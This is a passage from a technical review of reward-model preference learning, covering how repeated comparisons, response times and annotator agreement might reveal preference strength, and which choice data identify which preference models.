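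A simpler method, which fits each user's utility difference within its allowed range and averages the results, can need on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats. When a user's true difference is the largest possible, the estimate can be too low but never too high, and averaging over more users doesn't remove this bias. Aiyer and Shao propose a randomised method that needs only a constant number of repeats on average. In synthetic experiments with five models, that average was between 1 and 2.24, although some users had to make more comparisons.

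All of these methods infer the strength of a preference from how inconsistently people choose. In the college-admissions example, users always pick the response they prefer, so repeated comparisons don't show whether the grant is worth 1 unit or 10 units to the minority. The theorem excludes such users by assuming that everyone follows the same logistic curve. If $\beta$ varied between people, a decisive person with small utility differences would look the same as an indecisive person with large ones.

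Existing datasets also contain few comparisons per person. LM Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. The theorem requires several votes by the same user on the same task and pair of models.

### Response times and agreement

People often choose faster when their preference is stronger, so response times could reveal strength without repeated comparisons. The ResponseRank method of Kaufmann and colleagues sorts comparisons by response time, but only within groups where the times are comparable, such as comparisons by the same annotator. It then trains a reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster choices.

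Let $d_1, \dots, d_m$ be the gaps between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, in order from the fastest choice to the slowest. The loss is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\frac{e^{d_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{m}e^{d_i}}.$$

This is the Plackett–Luce loss for a ranking of comparisons. The 1 in the denominator represents an artificial comparison with a gap of zero. It is always ranked last, which encourages every real gap to be positive. With a single comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary reward-model loss. Suppose two comparisons have score gaps of 2 and 0.5. The loss is 0.78 if the comparison with the larger gap was faster and 1.93 if it was slower, whereas the ordinary loss is 0.60 in both cases.

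The method assumes that faster choices indicate stronger preferences within each group, but it doesn't need a formula that converts seconds into strength. If someone always picks the response they prefer, their choices determine only the order of the scores. If their response times also show which score gaps are larger, enough comparisons of gaps can determine the scores up to an added constant and a choice of unit. Each person's unit remains unknown, so this still doesn't show which response has the highest average utility.

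In simulations with 50 comparisons spread over five groups with different response speeds, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. In one setting, ResponseRank predicted 80.8% of choices correctly when it sorted response times within each group, compared with 76.9% for Bradley–Terry, but only 71.0% when it sorted all the response times together.

Response times were less useful on real data. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses and stated whether their preference was clear or slight. The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, averaged over 30 training runs.

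| Signal used to sort comparisons | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Sorting by response time did no better than sorting at random, and both were worse than Bradley–Terry. Response time may have done poorly because the recorded times included answering other questions and writing justifications. Stated strength gave a small gain that was not statistically significant.

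Sorting by agreement worked best, matching Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, computing agreement took four judgements per pair, while the Bradley–Terry model trained on one, so using fewer pairs did not reduce the annotation work. Agreement also estimates the pair probability, which unlimited pooled comparisons would reveal anyway.

### When the fitted model can't use the data

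Richer feedback can make predictions worse if the model is too simple for it. If developers fit the Luce model to three-way choices between "dog", "cat" and "feline", it scores "dog" above "cat" and predicts that people will prefer "dog" 67% of the time, although they split evenly between the two. Xu and colleagues' reward model made a similar error after training on four-way choices.

The context-dependent model fits both the pairs and the three-way choices in this example, but it can fail with more options. Suppose "kitty" is added to the list and cat lovers choose evenly among the three words for cat. The model still fits every pair and triple exactly. With all four words available, it predicts that 57% of people choose "dog", when only half do. With ten words for cat, it predicts 98%. The model assumes that the effects of rivals add up, so each new synonym halves the weight of every other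 word for cat. Pairs and triples identify its parameters, but only choices from larger sets can test this assumption.

ResponseRank gives each response a single score, which limits what it can learn from response times. If half the annotators quickly choose A over B and half quickly choose B over A, their response times suggest strong disagreement, but no pair of scores can put A far above B and also B far above A. A model with separate scores for each group might be able to use the same response times, but ResponseRank wasn't designed for that.

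### Which data identify which models

The table below assumes at least five responses and unlimited choices from every set of the relevant size. "Pairs by known person" means each person makes several linked comparisons, with stable rewards or a fixed group. "Mixed sizes" means pairs and triples from the same population.

A mixture of two groups counts as "identified" here even if there are rare exceptions, such as groups with exactly opposite preferences when their pairwise comparisons are pooled. Seshadri and colleagues cite a 2018 result that identifying even an equal mixture of two groups requires choices from sets of two different sizes, but this doesn't settle whether choices from triples alone identify typical mixtures.

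Free pair probabilities describe only choices between two responses, so data from larger sets don't identify them without a further assumption. For set-dependent scores, the entry for full rankings depends on the assumption that people rank responses by repeatedly choosing the best one remaining, which produces choices from sets of every size.

| Model | Pooled pairs | Pairs by known person | Best-of-three only | Full rankings | Mixed sizes |
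|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | Identified | Identified | Identified | Identified | Identified |
| Free pair probabilities | Identified | Identified | Not identified | Not identified | Identified |
| Correlated normal rewards | Partly identified | Identified | Unknown | Identified | Identified |
| Two groups with separate scores | Identified | Identified | Unknown | Identified | Identified |
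| Set-dependent scores (context-dependent model) | Partly identified | Partly identified | Partly identified | Identified | Identified |
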